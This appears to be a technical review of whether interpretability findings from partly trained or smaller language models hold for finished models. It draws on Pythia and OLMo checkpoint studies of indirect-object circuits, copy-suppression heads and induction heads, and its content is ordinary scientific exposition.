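# Do interpretability findings on partially trained models hold for fully trained ones?

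## What partly trained models are and what it means for a finding to hold

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output, and by what steps. Much of this work concerns language models, and researchers often study a model other than the one they care about. They use a copy saved partway through training, a smaller relative, or a version trained briefly for the purpose. They do this sometimes because the finished model costs too much to train or study, and sometimes because it does not exist yet. The findings are then useful only so far as they also describe the finished model. Some do and some do not, depending largely on the kind of finding.

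### Basic terms

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In pretraining, it does this on a very large body of text. After each batch of tokens, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct next tokens more probable. Each adjustment is called a step, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. "Final model" can mean the model at the end of pretraining or the model after fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples that usually follows pretraining.

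Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and at every token position it keeps a running vector of activations, the residual stream, to which each layer adds something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in layer ℓ as two additions (leaving out a normalisation step):

h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

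The attention part consists of several attention heads, each of which copies information from some token positions to others. A head's attention weights determine how much it copies from each position. The MLP part works on each position separately and consists of neurons, units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a nonlinear function. Because the model sums the contributions, a researcher can remove or swap one of them and leave the rest in place.

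A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to one recognisable property of the input, such as the text being in French. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to read such a property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to see what depends on it. Patching replaces an activation with the one from another input. For example, a model given "The keys on the cabinet" should prefer "are" to "is". If patching in a single head's activation from "The key on the cabinet" shifts the preference towards "is", that head carries information about grammatical number.

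A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) call a circuit faithful if they can corrupt everything outside it without changing that behaviour. In practice, they look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80 percent of the whole model's performance.

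### Four kinds of stand-in

Researchers use four rather different things in place of a finished model:

- a checkpoint from the middle of the final model's own training run;
- the end product of a separate, shorter run;
- a smaller model, usually trained on the same data;
- a copy of a finished model that someone has quickly fine-tuned to show a behaviour of interest.

A mid-run checkpoint differs from the model produced by a short run, even when both have seen the same number of tokens, because developers vary the learning rate during training. The learning rate sets how large each adjustment of the weights is. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) describes the common cosine schedule, in which the rate climbs during a short warmup and then falls along a cosine curve to a minimum at the planned end of the run. The planned length therefore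 affects every step. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) concludes that a checkpoint halfway through one run is not equivalent to a point in a run planned for another length.

The Pythia models, which much of the work in this area uses, illustrate the size of the gap. Their learning rate fell to 10 percent of its peak over 300 billion tokens. The formula puts the rate at about 55 percent of the peak halfway through, whereas a separate run planned for 150 billion tokens would have reached 10 percent by that point. The gap is larger for early checkpoints, because the rate was still at about 98 percent of the peak a tenth of the way through training.

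*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that the best predictions at any given number of steps always came from the run whose learning-rate schedule ended there. A checkpoint from the middle of a longer run therefore predicts less well than a model can after the same amount of training. The effect is easier to see with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. The loss, a measure of prediction error, stays fairly high while the rate is constant and drops sharply once the decay begins.

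Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain the drop by picturing the loss as a river valley. While the learning rate is high, each adjustment is large, so the weights bounce between the steep hillsides but also move quickly along the river. Lowering the rate damps the bouncing, and as the weights settle near the river, the progress they had already made shows up in the loss. The river valley is a conjecture about the shape of the loss, though the researchers derive several observed loss curves from it. In a toy model of word pairs, they also found that the network learned the predictable tokens while the rate was constant, and that the decay improved its predictions where several continuations were plausible. If that carries over to real models, a mid-run checkpoint is not only noisier than a decayed one but also worse at predictions where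 several continuations are plausible.

These studies measured loss and benchmark scores and did not look at heads or features. They do suggest that a laboratory can turn a mid-run checkpoint into a properly finished short run with modest extra compute, because learning-rate decay can start from any checkpoint of a constant-rate run, and a decay phase of 10 to 20 percent of the total steps is usually enough.

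A smaller model has usually completed its training schedule, but it has fewer layers and heads, so none of its heads corresponds by construction to a given head in the larger model. A fine-tuned copy starts from the original's weights, so its heads correspond exactly to the original's. It is unclear, though, whether a behaviour added by brief fine-tuning works inside the model in the same way as one that developed over long training.

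### Cost, and the public checkpoints

The main argument for using stand-ins is that they cost less. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) needed 510 GPU-hours to train their 70-million-parameter model and 72,300, about 140 times as many, to train their 12-billion-parameter one. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) estimated that training a 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or $2.75 million at rental prices. Analysing large models also takes a lot of computation, which is why Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit search. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, used the 14-million-parameter Pythia model to develop its procedure and then moved to the 410-million-parameter one, which performed nearly as well as the 12-billion-parameter model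 and was still practical to analyse.

Researchers outside the large laboratories depend on the few developers who publish intermediate checkpoints. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, consists of 16 models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on their data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at initialisation, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

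Biderman and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not tell what training reliably produces from what happened by chance in a single run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) fills part of that gap with 45 new runs, using nine more seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and about 7,000 checkpoints in total. Runs of the same size differ only in their seed, which determines the initial weights and the composition of the batches.

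The OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI are the other main resource. The first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps. With Olmo 3, the institute published intermediate checkpoints from every stage of training, including fine-tuning. But the public record of early training is less complete for some models than for others. According to Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, it starts after 2 million tokens for Pythia 1B, 2 billion for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for the related OLMoE. In the Pythia models, several well-known kinds of attention head form between 2 and 10 billion tokens. If OLMoE follows a similar timetable, these heads have already formed by its first public checkpoint.

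### What may hold

"The finding still holds" can mean at least five things. We can illustrate them with induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the model predicts B. The individual heads in the table are ones Xu identified in Pythia 1B, but the example of a direction is invented.

| Kind of finding | Example of a claim | What it takes to hold |
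|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model continues repeated sequences | The final model gives the same kind of output |
| Algorithm | One head records which token came before each position; a later head finds the match and copies what followed | The final model goes through the same steps, in whichever heads |
| Identity of components | Layer 3, head 5 does the first step and layer 4, head 4 the second | The same heads still do the same jobs |
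| Direction in activation space | A certain direction in layer 3 marks tokens that have occurred before | The same direction still carries that meaning |
| Timing | Induction heads form after 2 to 5 billion tokens | Another run shows them at a similar point |

Barez and colleagues warn that a stable capability does not imply a stable implementation. The table suggests why, since a model can behave the same way after its algorithm changes, and can keep the same algorithm even when a completely different set of heads carries it out.

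Even behaviour is less fixed than accuracy scores suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Fully trained Pythia models that differed only in their seed agreed at about 0.5. Checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000, less than a tenth of the way through training, agreed with their own final versions about as closely. Agreement between seeds is therefore a sensible standard for judging a partly trained stand-in, because even a second full training run would not agree perfectly with the first.

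It makes sense to call two components the same only within one run, or between a model and its fine-tuned copy. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so "layer 4, head 4" in one seed has no particular relation to the head with that number in another. Even within one run, a feature's direction may change between checkpoints. Barez and colleagues point out that checkpoints may represent the same information in different bases (coordinate systems), so a probe fitted at one checkpoint performs worse at another although the information is still there.

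Claims about algorithms are the hardest to check, because comparing two algorithms normally requires describing both first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a method that doesn't need these descriptions. They alter parts of a model outside its circuit to produce variants that should still run the same algorithm. They then measure how well a linear transformation maps one network's activations onto another's. If a model's variants are no closer to it than they are to a second model, the two models count as equivalent.

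Sun and Toneva tried this on a task in which the model must name the person who receives an object. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, and the authors conclude that for this task it would be enough to interpret the 160-million-parameter Pythia model in place of the 2.8-billion one. The result is encouraging for the use of small models as stand-ins, but the procedure requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. That knowledge came from earlier work on the same models, including the large ones, so the test did not avoid the need to analyze large models. It also did not compare checkpoints.

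### Trott's five kinds of correspondence

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two models to have the "same" circuit, and distinguishes five ways in which they may correspond:

- functional: components in both models meet the same definition of a job;
- developmental: they appear at similar points in training;
- positional: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth;
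- relational: they connect to other components in similar ways;
- configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum and the other four as additional evidence. The scheme is close to the table above. Developmental correspondence takes the place of timing, and positional correspondence is a looser form of component identity.

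He tested two of the five, the developmental and the positional, on about the simplest mechanism available: heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The material was nine seeds each of Pythia at 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints, reading English stories. For each head he computed the average share of attention that went from a token to the one before it:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

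Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j.

Trott found that the timing of these heads was much more regular than their position. In every model size, the strongest head emerged at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variance across all models and seeds. Larger models were slightly earlier and reached higher values. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads ended up in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and their positions across model sizes had little in common beyond a weak tendency towards the middle layers.

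Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about partly trained models. Trott measured where heads attend but did not ablate any, so, as he acknowledges, it is still an open question whether the models rely on them. The regular curve tracks the highest score among all heads at each step, so it would look the same whether one head scored highest throughout or different heads did at different steps. We would have to follow individual heads through a single run to find out whether a head found early still has the same function at the end.

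### Measuring overlap

Studies that do follow individual components compare the circuit at an early checkpoint with the circuit at the end of training. Three measures of their similarity are in use. Recall is the share of the final circuit that was already present at the early checkpoint. Jaccard overlap is the number of components the two circuits share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Turnover is the share of the early circuit's components that are no longer in the circuit at the end.

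Suppose the final circuit has four heads, the early one has five, and they share two. Recall is 2/4, or 0.5. Together they contain 4 + 5 − 2 = 7 different heads, so the Jaccard overlap is 2/7, about 0.29. Turnover is 3/5, since three of the five early heads are not in the final circuit.

The same result can look strong or weak depending on the measure. Recall is unaffected by early heads that later drop out, so a search that selects many heads can score well even if most of them do. For example, an early set of twenty heads that includes all four final ones has a recall of 1 but a Jaccard overlap of only 0.2. In his work on induction heads, Xu could recover two-thirds of the final circuit within the first 0.3 to 2 percent of training, but the Jaccard overlap between the early and final circuits was only 0.29 to 0.33. Recall is useful for deciding where to look in the final model, but someone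 who plans to ablate or monitor the heads found early should care more about turnover.

Sets of heads can also be related even when their overlap is low. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, and random sets of five and four would share 0.16 heads on average, so sharing two is far above chance. All three measures also depend on a cut-off. Xu counts a head as an induction head when it attends to the right position at least 50 times as strongly as to others, so a head that slips from 51 to 49 times no longer counts as part of the circuit, even though it has hardly changed.

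### Leftovers of earlier training

Most interpretability research examines only one snapshot of a model, usually from the end of pretraining. Saphra (2023) criticizes this practice in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, by comparing it with biology, where a trait often makes sense only if you know how it evolved. The human tailbone is a remnant of something that once had a function, and a trained network may contain remnants too. Early in training, language models behave much like simple tables of which words follow which, and they learn more complex linguistic patterns later. Structures that were useful early on may persist after the model stops depending on them, and a researcher who examines only the final model may mistake them for essential parts.

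Saphra gives an example from her own research, in which she and her co-authors found that text classifiers fine-tuned with different seeds fell into separate clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training runs became trapped in one cluster or the other. But the weaker cluster might equally have consisted of slower runs that would eventually move to the better one, and the researchers could not tell which was true from the final models alone. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others did cross over. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints. She acknowledges that causal claims still need interventions, and that simple observations, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, do not require looking at earlier checkpoints.

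Researchers act on the opposing assumption, that one snapshot is enough, more often than they defend it. A partial defence comes from people otherwise sympathetic to Saphra. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed a research programme to study how structure forms in a network through phase changes, short stretches of training in which behaviour or mechanism changes rapidly. But Daniel Murfet, a co-author, guessed in the discussion below the post that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition itself, so there is no need to replay training step by step. If he is right, a single checkpoint can be enough if it is the right one, which may well come before the final one.

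Saphra's argument is about interpreting fully trained models, but it is also relevant to findings from partly trained ones. If remnants are common, a head or feature found at an early checkpoint may remain in the final model and respond to the same inputs, but no longer affect the output. A search based only on attention patterns would still find it, so recall and Jaccard overlap would count it as a success. Checking whether it still affects the output requires an ablation in the final model.

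## Indirect object identification: the algorithm persists while the heads change

To follow a circuit through training, researchers need one they already understand in a finished model. The best-understood example belongs to a small task called indirect object identification. The model is given the opening "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the tempting wrong one is "John", the subject, whose name has already occurred twice. The usual score is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is

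LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it is positive when the right name is more probable and negative when the repeated one is.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 percent of such sentences. They propose that it finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

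An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. The better the match, the more the head attends to that position, and it copies over a value computed there. The circuit uses this mechanism in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads get similar information by another route. Earlier heads have marked the token after the first "John" as following that name, and the induction heads attend to this token. Both kinds of head pass on the position of the first "John".
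2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. Their output changes the queries of the heads in the next step, which then attend less to "John".
3. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues found these steps by working backwards from the output with path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then took one head's output from the second run and let it reach only a chosen part of the model, such as the queries of the name movers, while holding the other heads at their original values. The change in the logit difference measures how much that connection matters. Ordinary patching lets a change spread through all later layers, so it cannot separate a head that affects the output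 directly from one that acts only through other heads.

The full circuit has 26 heads and keeps 87 percent of the model's logit difference. The list is probably incomplete, because Wang and colleagues found that removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. Some heads in the circuit lower the logit of the correct name, and others are backups that matter only when other heads are missing. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by just 5 percent, because the backups began to copy the name instead. If a fully trained model can lose its name movers and still answer correctly, it might also lose some of them during training without any visible effect.

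### Following the circuit through training

Tigges and colleagues tested whether such a description depends on the checkpoint. They searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at every checkpoint over the 300 billion tokens of training, and measured only behaviour in the two larger models. "Final" in their study means the end of pretraining. Besides indirect object identification, they used three tasks:

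- gendered pronouns: after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", the model should prefer "he" to "she";
- greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should choose two digits above 32;
- subject-verb agreement, as in the earlier example of the keys on the cabinet.

Testing every connection separately at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so they used edge attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much the score would change if a connection carried the activation from a corrupted input. This method scores all connections in a fixed number of passes through the model. They then built the smallest circuit that met their 80 percent standard from the highest-scoring connections, using at most 5 percent of the total.

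The heads that each task needs appeared at about the time the models learned the task. Name movers formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the rise in performance. The greater-than task depends partly on successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Successor heads and induction heads both formed at around 2 billion tokens.

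But heads did not always keep their functions. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost that function towards the end of training, as head 0 in layer 11 became better at it. Performance on the tasks remained stable. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, the kind of compensation seen in the backup name movers, could explain this stability, but they did not test it.

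To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they reverse-engineered the final circuit for indirect object identification and checked three of its connections at earlier checkpoints. For each connection they used path patching to calculate

share = effect of the recognised heads on the next stage ÷ effect of all heads that could reach that stage

They applied this to the heads that write directly to the output, to the S-inhibition heads acting on the name movers, and to the induction and duplicate-token heads acting on the S-inhibition heads. At every checkpoint they decided again which heads counted as recognised, using tests of what each head does. The name-mover test, for example, measures how often a head would put a name among the five most likely next tokens if it attended only to that name. The shares could therefore stay high even if every head had changed.

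The shares stayed high in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads writing to the output accounted for more than 70 percent of the effect at their stage, and the other shares were generally above 50 percent. None of the shares shifted sharply when individual heads gained or lost a function.

This is good evidence that the broad algorithm persists, but the test is fairly coarse. At a share of 50 percent, half of the effect still comes from heads that fit none of the categories, and a head counted as a name mover if it passed a threshold of only 10 percent. The first share also combines name movers with copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already occurred and that the model is about to predict. This share could therefore stay the same even if the model came to rely less on promoting "Mary" and more on suppressing "John".

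The Pythia circuit also differs somewhat from the one in GPT-2 small, where copy-suppression heads lower the correct name's score and hurt performance. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help in Pythia, because they mainly lower the score of the wrong name, which occurs most often. This may partly explain why Sun and Toneva measured so little equivalence between the two families on a similar task. The circuit also varies somewhat within Pythia, since the 160-million-parameter model doesn't use duplicate-token heads and the larger models do.

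### How much the set of components changes

Tigges and colleagues also compared the sets of components in the circuits, using a running average of the Jaccard overlap between each checkpoint and the earlier ones. Circuits fluctuated more in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models than in larger ones. They gradually became more similar to the final circuit, although components kept entering and leaving. In the gendered-pronoun task, the circuit changed substantially even late in training. It is unclear whether the model had replaced some components with equivalent ones or had started to solve the task differently, because the researchers tested whether the algorithm stayed the same only for indirect object identification. The pronoun task relies mostly on MLP layers, whose functions are harder to classify than those of attention heads.

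In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how the work is distributed among heads. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated, so the right answers are opposite. At the last word, they replaced the outputs of a few heads with those from the other sentence and checked whether the model ranked the other sentence's answer above the original one. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this happened for more than 90 percent of the pairs.

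In the most closely followed run of Pythia-160M, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 to the end of pretraining. Over the same period, the share of sentences in which the best single head was enough to switch the answer fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent. The smallest sufficient set of heads found changed size twelve times, ranging from one head to five. Some of these changes could come from small movements across the 90 percent threshold for sufficiency, but the fall from 93 to 29 percent does not depend on a threshold. At the peak, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that a single head carried the answer, which would have been wrong for the final model.

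It would also have been wrong for most other training runs. He and colleagues examined the final models from ten Pythia-160M runs with different seeds, all of which scored between 91 and 99 percent. One head was sufficient in two runs, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five. The number of heads therefore depends partly on chance, so even a fully trained model is a poor guide to the number in another fully trained model of the same design.

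The turnover also occurs outside this task. Xu found it among induction heads, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that the leading heads for subject-verb agreement often change after the behaviour has settled.

### A preference for the wrong name

Tigges and colleagues tested for the algorithm only at checkpoints where all the relevant types of head had already appeared. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked earlier in training and found that Pythia models go through a stage in which they prefer the wrong name.

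The 160-million-parameter model performed worst at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, when it preferred the right name in only 31.7 percent of sentences. Guessing would give 50 percent. The loss alone would not have revealed this problem, because the model was still getting better at predicting text in general. Its loss on a fixed sample fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

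The result held in nine further runs with different seeds, data orders or initial weights. All fell below 50 percent, to an average of 27.7 percent. The preference also appeared with new names, new sentence templates and two-token names, but it is only relative. At the low point, "John" has an average probability of about 2.4 percent and "Mary" about 1.2 percent, and in nearly 99 percent of sentences the most likely next token is neither name.

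To investigate which positions in the sentence matter, Dahiya and Blondin then replaced the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with activations from a matching sentence in which a third person, such as Alice, gives the drink. The model still had to choose between "Mary" and "John". At the low point, the original activations harmed the answer. Replacing them raised the average logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, so the model went from preferring the wrong name to preferring the right one. By the end of pretraining, the activations at this position had become essential to the answer, and the same intervention lowered the logit difference from +3.790 to −0.333.

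Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects as the new name, +0.920 at the low point and −4.126 at the end, so the effects come from destroying the original information. The reversal occurred only at the second "John". Replacing the activations at the first "John" helped at both checkpoints, and replacing those at "Mary" or at the token after the first "John" did harm at both. Because the intervention replaces everything the model has stored at a position, it does not show which part of the information at the second "John" is harmful early on.

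### Copying develops before suppression

To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each head in turn and selected those whose replacement improved the answer. This left 21 of the 144 heads in the 160-million-parameter model. They then tested the selected heads together on new names and templates, replacing each head's output at the last word with its average over sentences in which no name is repeated. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.29 in the 410-million one and 0.38 in the 1-billion one.

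In a second experiment, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the values that these heads read at the first "John" with values for the other name. In the 160-million-parameter model, the logit of the repeated name fell by about 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by about 2.3. This showed that the heads copy whichever name they read, and that at this stage they mostly raise the logit of the repeated one.

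If heads are chosen because removing them raises the logit difference, removing them will probably raise it on new sentences too. Dahiya and Blondin therefore built 200 comparison sets from heads in the same layers with similar attention patterns and outputs. In the 160-million-parameter model, removing any one of these sets raised the logit difference by at most 0.06, while removing the copying heads raised it by 1.09 on the same sentences. But in another model of this size, which they had trained themselves, removing the comparison set with the largest effect raised it almost as much as removing the chosen heads.

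The early model lacks a way to suppress the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin identified the head whose removal did the most damage at the end of pretraining and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, this is layer 8, head 9. In the final model, it directs 93 percent of its attention from the last word to the second "John" and strongly lowers that name's logit, as copy-suppression heads do. At the low point, it directs less than 1 percent of its attention there and has almost no direct effect on the name's logit. Only 1,000 steps later, it directs 85 percent there.

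They also copied the head's final weights into the checkpoint at the low point, left everything else as it was, and ran the model normally. The table gives the results for three model sizes.

| Model | Low point | Accuracy there | LD there | LD after the transplant | LD at the end of pretraining | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | step 2,000 | 31.7% | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% |
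| Pythia 410M | step 2,000 | 29.3% | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | step 1,000 | 36.3% | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% |

In each case, transplanting a single head from the final model reversed the average preference. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 11 percent of the gain, so the effect does not come just from adding later weights. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early head's output by sixteen at the low point, the 160-million-parameter model still preferred the wrong name, so the early head is not doing the same job too weakly. A researcher who studied this head at step 2,000 would have learned very little about its later function.

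But the final model does not depend on this head alone. Removing it from the finished 160-million-parameter model lowered the logit difference by 2.66, but the model still preferred the right name in 78 percent of sentences. The two larger models still did so in at least 90 percent.

Dahiya and Blondin trained ten very small transformers on sequences of three symbols to see what could make copying develop first. In most sequences the right answer was the last symbol, but when the last symbol repeated the first, the right answer was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on the rarer kind of sequence, and in nine of them the effect of disrupting the repeated symbol later reversed. So a common copying rule with a rare exception is enough to produce the pattern, but it is not known whether this explains the behavior of the Pythia models.

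### How the two studies fit together

One study reports a stable algorithm and the other a reversal, but they mostly describe different periods of training. The low points come after 2 to 4 billion tokens, when the name movers are only beginning to form. Tigges and colleagues started their test once the circuit was complete, and they consider circuits found while performance is still poor generally not meaningful. Dahiya and Blondin show that such circuits can be informative about the early model. But a component found early may not have the same effect later.

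The finished circuit suggests an explanation for the reversal at the second "John". In the final model, the S-inhibition heads read from this position that the name is a repetition, and copy-suppression heads also attend to it. Without the information stored there, the model loses its main way of telling the two names apart. In the early model, these heads are hardly active, but other heads already copy names, and a name that occurs twice has an advantage. This explanation goes slightly beyond what the patching experiment can show, but it fits the results for the copying heads and the transplant.

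The same heads can also reverse their effect during training. In the official 160-million-parameter model, the copying heads that had harmed the answer at the low point eventually began to help. An overlap measure would still count these heads as stable if they were in both the early and the final circuit. An engineer who removed them because they were harmful at step 2,000 would make the final model worse.

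It is sensible to check that a checkpoint can do the task before interpreting its circuit. As the low point shows, the loss is not enough to establish this, and even accuracy above chance may not be. Dahiya and Blondin repeated the patching experiment on the greater-than task, replacing the activations at the last two digits of the starting year. In all three models, this raised the score by between 0.08 and 0.32 at step 1,000 but lowered it by between 0.67 and 0.74 at the end of pretraining. The effect reversed even in the 410-million-parameter model, which was already right in 55 percent of cases at step 1,000. It is safer to wait until performance is close to its final level, although neither study establishes an exact threshold.

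### How far the results reach

The evidence for a stable algorithm comes from only one of the four tasks in which Tigges and colleagues tracked components, and from models of a single family that share their architecture and training data. They chose tasks that small models can learn. Such tasks may have few good solutions, and if so, it would not be surprising for a model to keep the one it finds. The researchers think that harder tasks, which allow more varied algorithms, may show different trends. They did not examine fine-tuned models.

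Dahiya and Blondin also found the reversal in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, in two GPT-2 models with different seeds, and in OLMo 1B, where the same kind of patching changed the logit difference by +0.04 early in training and by −5.14 at the end. In the GPT-2 models, as in Pythia, the head that later suppressed the repeated name had almost no effect at an early checkpoint, but it was a different head in each model. They fully analyzed copying and suppression only in the three Pythia models in the table, so the reversal may happen differently in the other models.

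Not every task shows the dip, either. For subject-verb agreement, they replaced the activations at a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, and the effect was small and positive throughout training, +0.020 at step 256 and +0.022 at the end. On factual questions in which a wrong entity competes with the right one, accuracy fell from 57 percent at step 512 to 8 percent at step 3,000, then recovered to 92 percent by the end. The tasks with a clear dip all have a tempting wrong answer in the prompt. For such tasks especially, a circuit from an early checkpoint may show how the model makes the mistake rather than how it later avoids it.

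## Induction heads and attention sinks in three one-billion-parameter models

Induction heads are part of the indirect-object circuit, but they also have a simpler function that is easier to follow through training. In a sequence A B … A, they raise the logit of B. A previous-token head first records at B's position that B follows A, and the induction head, in a later layer, uses that record to find B and copy it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a single layer is not enough because B and the second A initially have no information in common to match.

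### The phase change

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked induction heads through the training of 34 transformers. They called a head an induction head if, on repeated sequences of random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and its output raised the attended token's logit. In models with more than one layer, these heads appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

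The models' use of context improved over the same period. Olsson and colleagues measured it as

score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

averaged over many texts. A high score means that the additional context helps the model a lot. The score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there for the rest of training. The change was large enough to appear as a bump in the overall loss curve. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always preceded "Dursley".

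To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head's key at position j mixed in the key of the previous token:

k′ⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Here, s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. With this change, a single layer can do the matching. One-layer models normally show neither induction heads nor the jump in the score, but mixing the keys improved their score. It also made the jump come earlier in deeper models. In small models, removing the induction heads removed much of the benefit of context.

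Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models. They also warned that the case for induction heads is stronger at the transition than at the end of training, because a lot could change inside a model while the score stays constant. Later studies have examined whether the same heads remain in place and stay important.

### How Xu scores a head

Xu tracked individual heads across eight to ten checkpoints of each of three models. Pythia 1B has 128 attention heads and was trained on 300 billion tokens. OLMo 1B has 256 heads and was trained on about 3 trillion. OLMoE also has 256 heads and was trained on 5.1 trillion, but it is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer uses only eight of its 64 MLP blocks for any one token. As a result, about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. "Final" here means the end of pretraining.

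The test material consists of 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each contains A B somewhere and ends with a second A. For every head, Xu calculates

selectivity = attention from the last position to B ÷ average attention to the other positions

and admits the head to the induction circuit if the result is at least 50. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the paper that introduces the method, writes the denominator as perfectly uniform attention. That would cap the ratio at 255, but he reports values in the millions for some patterns, so he must have divided by the measured average. On that reading, a head passes with only about 16 percent of its attention on B.

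The same calculation works for other patterns, such as attention to the previous token, to an earlier copy of the current token (as in a duplicate-token head) or to the first token of the sequence. Each head belongs to the class in which it scores highest, if that score is at least 30. To check whether the cut-off means the same thing early and late in training, Xu measured selectivity for randomly chosen targets at five checkpoints of Pythia 1B. At each checkpoint, 99 percent of these scores were below about 2.1, so the cut-off does not need to be recalibrated.

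Attention patterns alone do not show that a model uses a head. Xu therefore set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and counted how often the final model still ranked B first. As a control, he removed an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

| Model | Final induction heads | Accuracy, intact | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | layer 4 head 4; layer 7 heads 0, 1 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
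| OLMo 1B | layer 2 head 11; layer 4 head 12; layer 12 head 8 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
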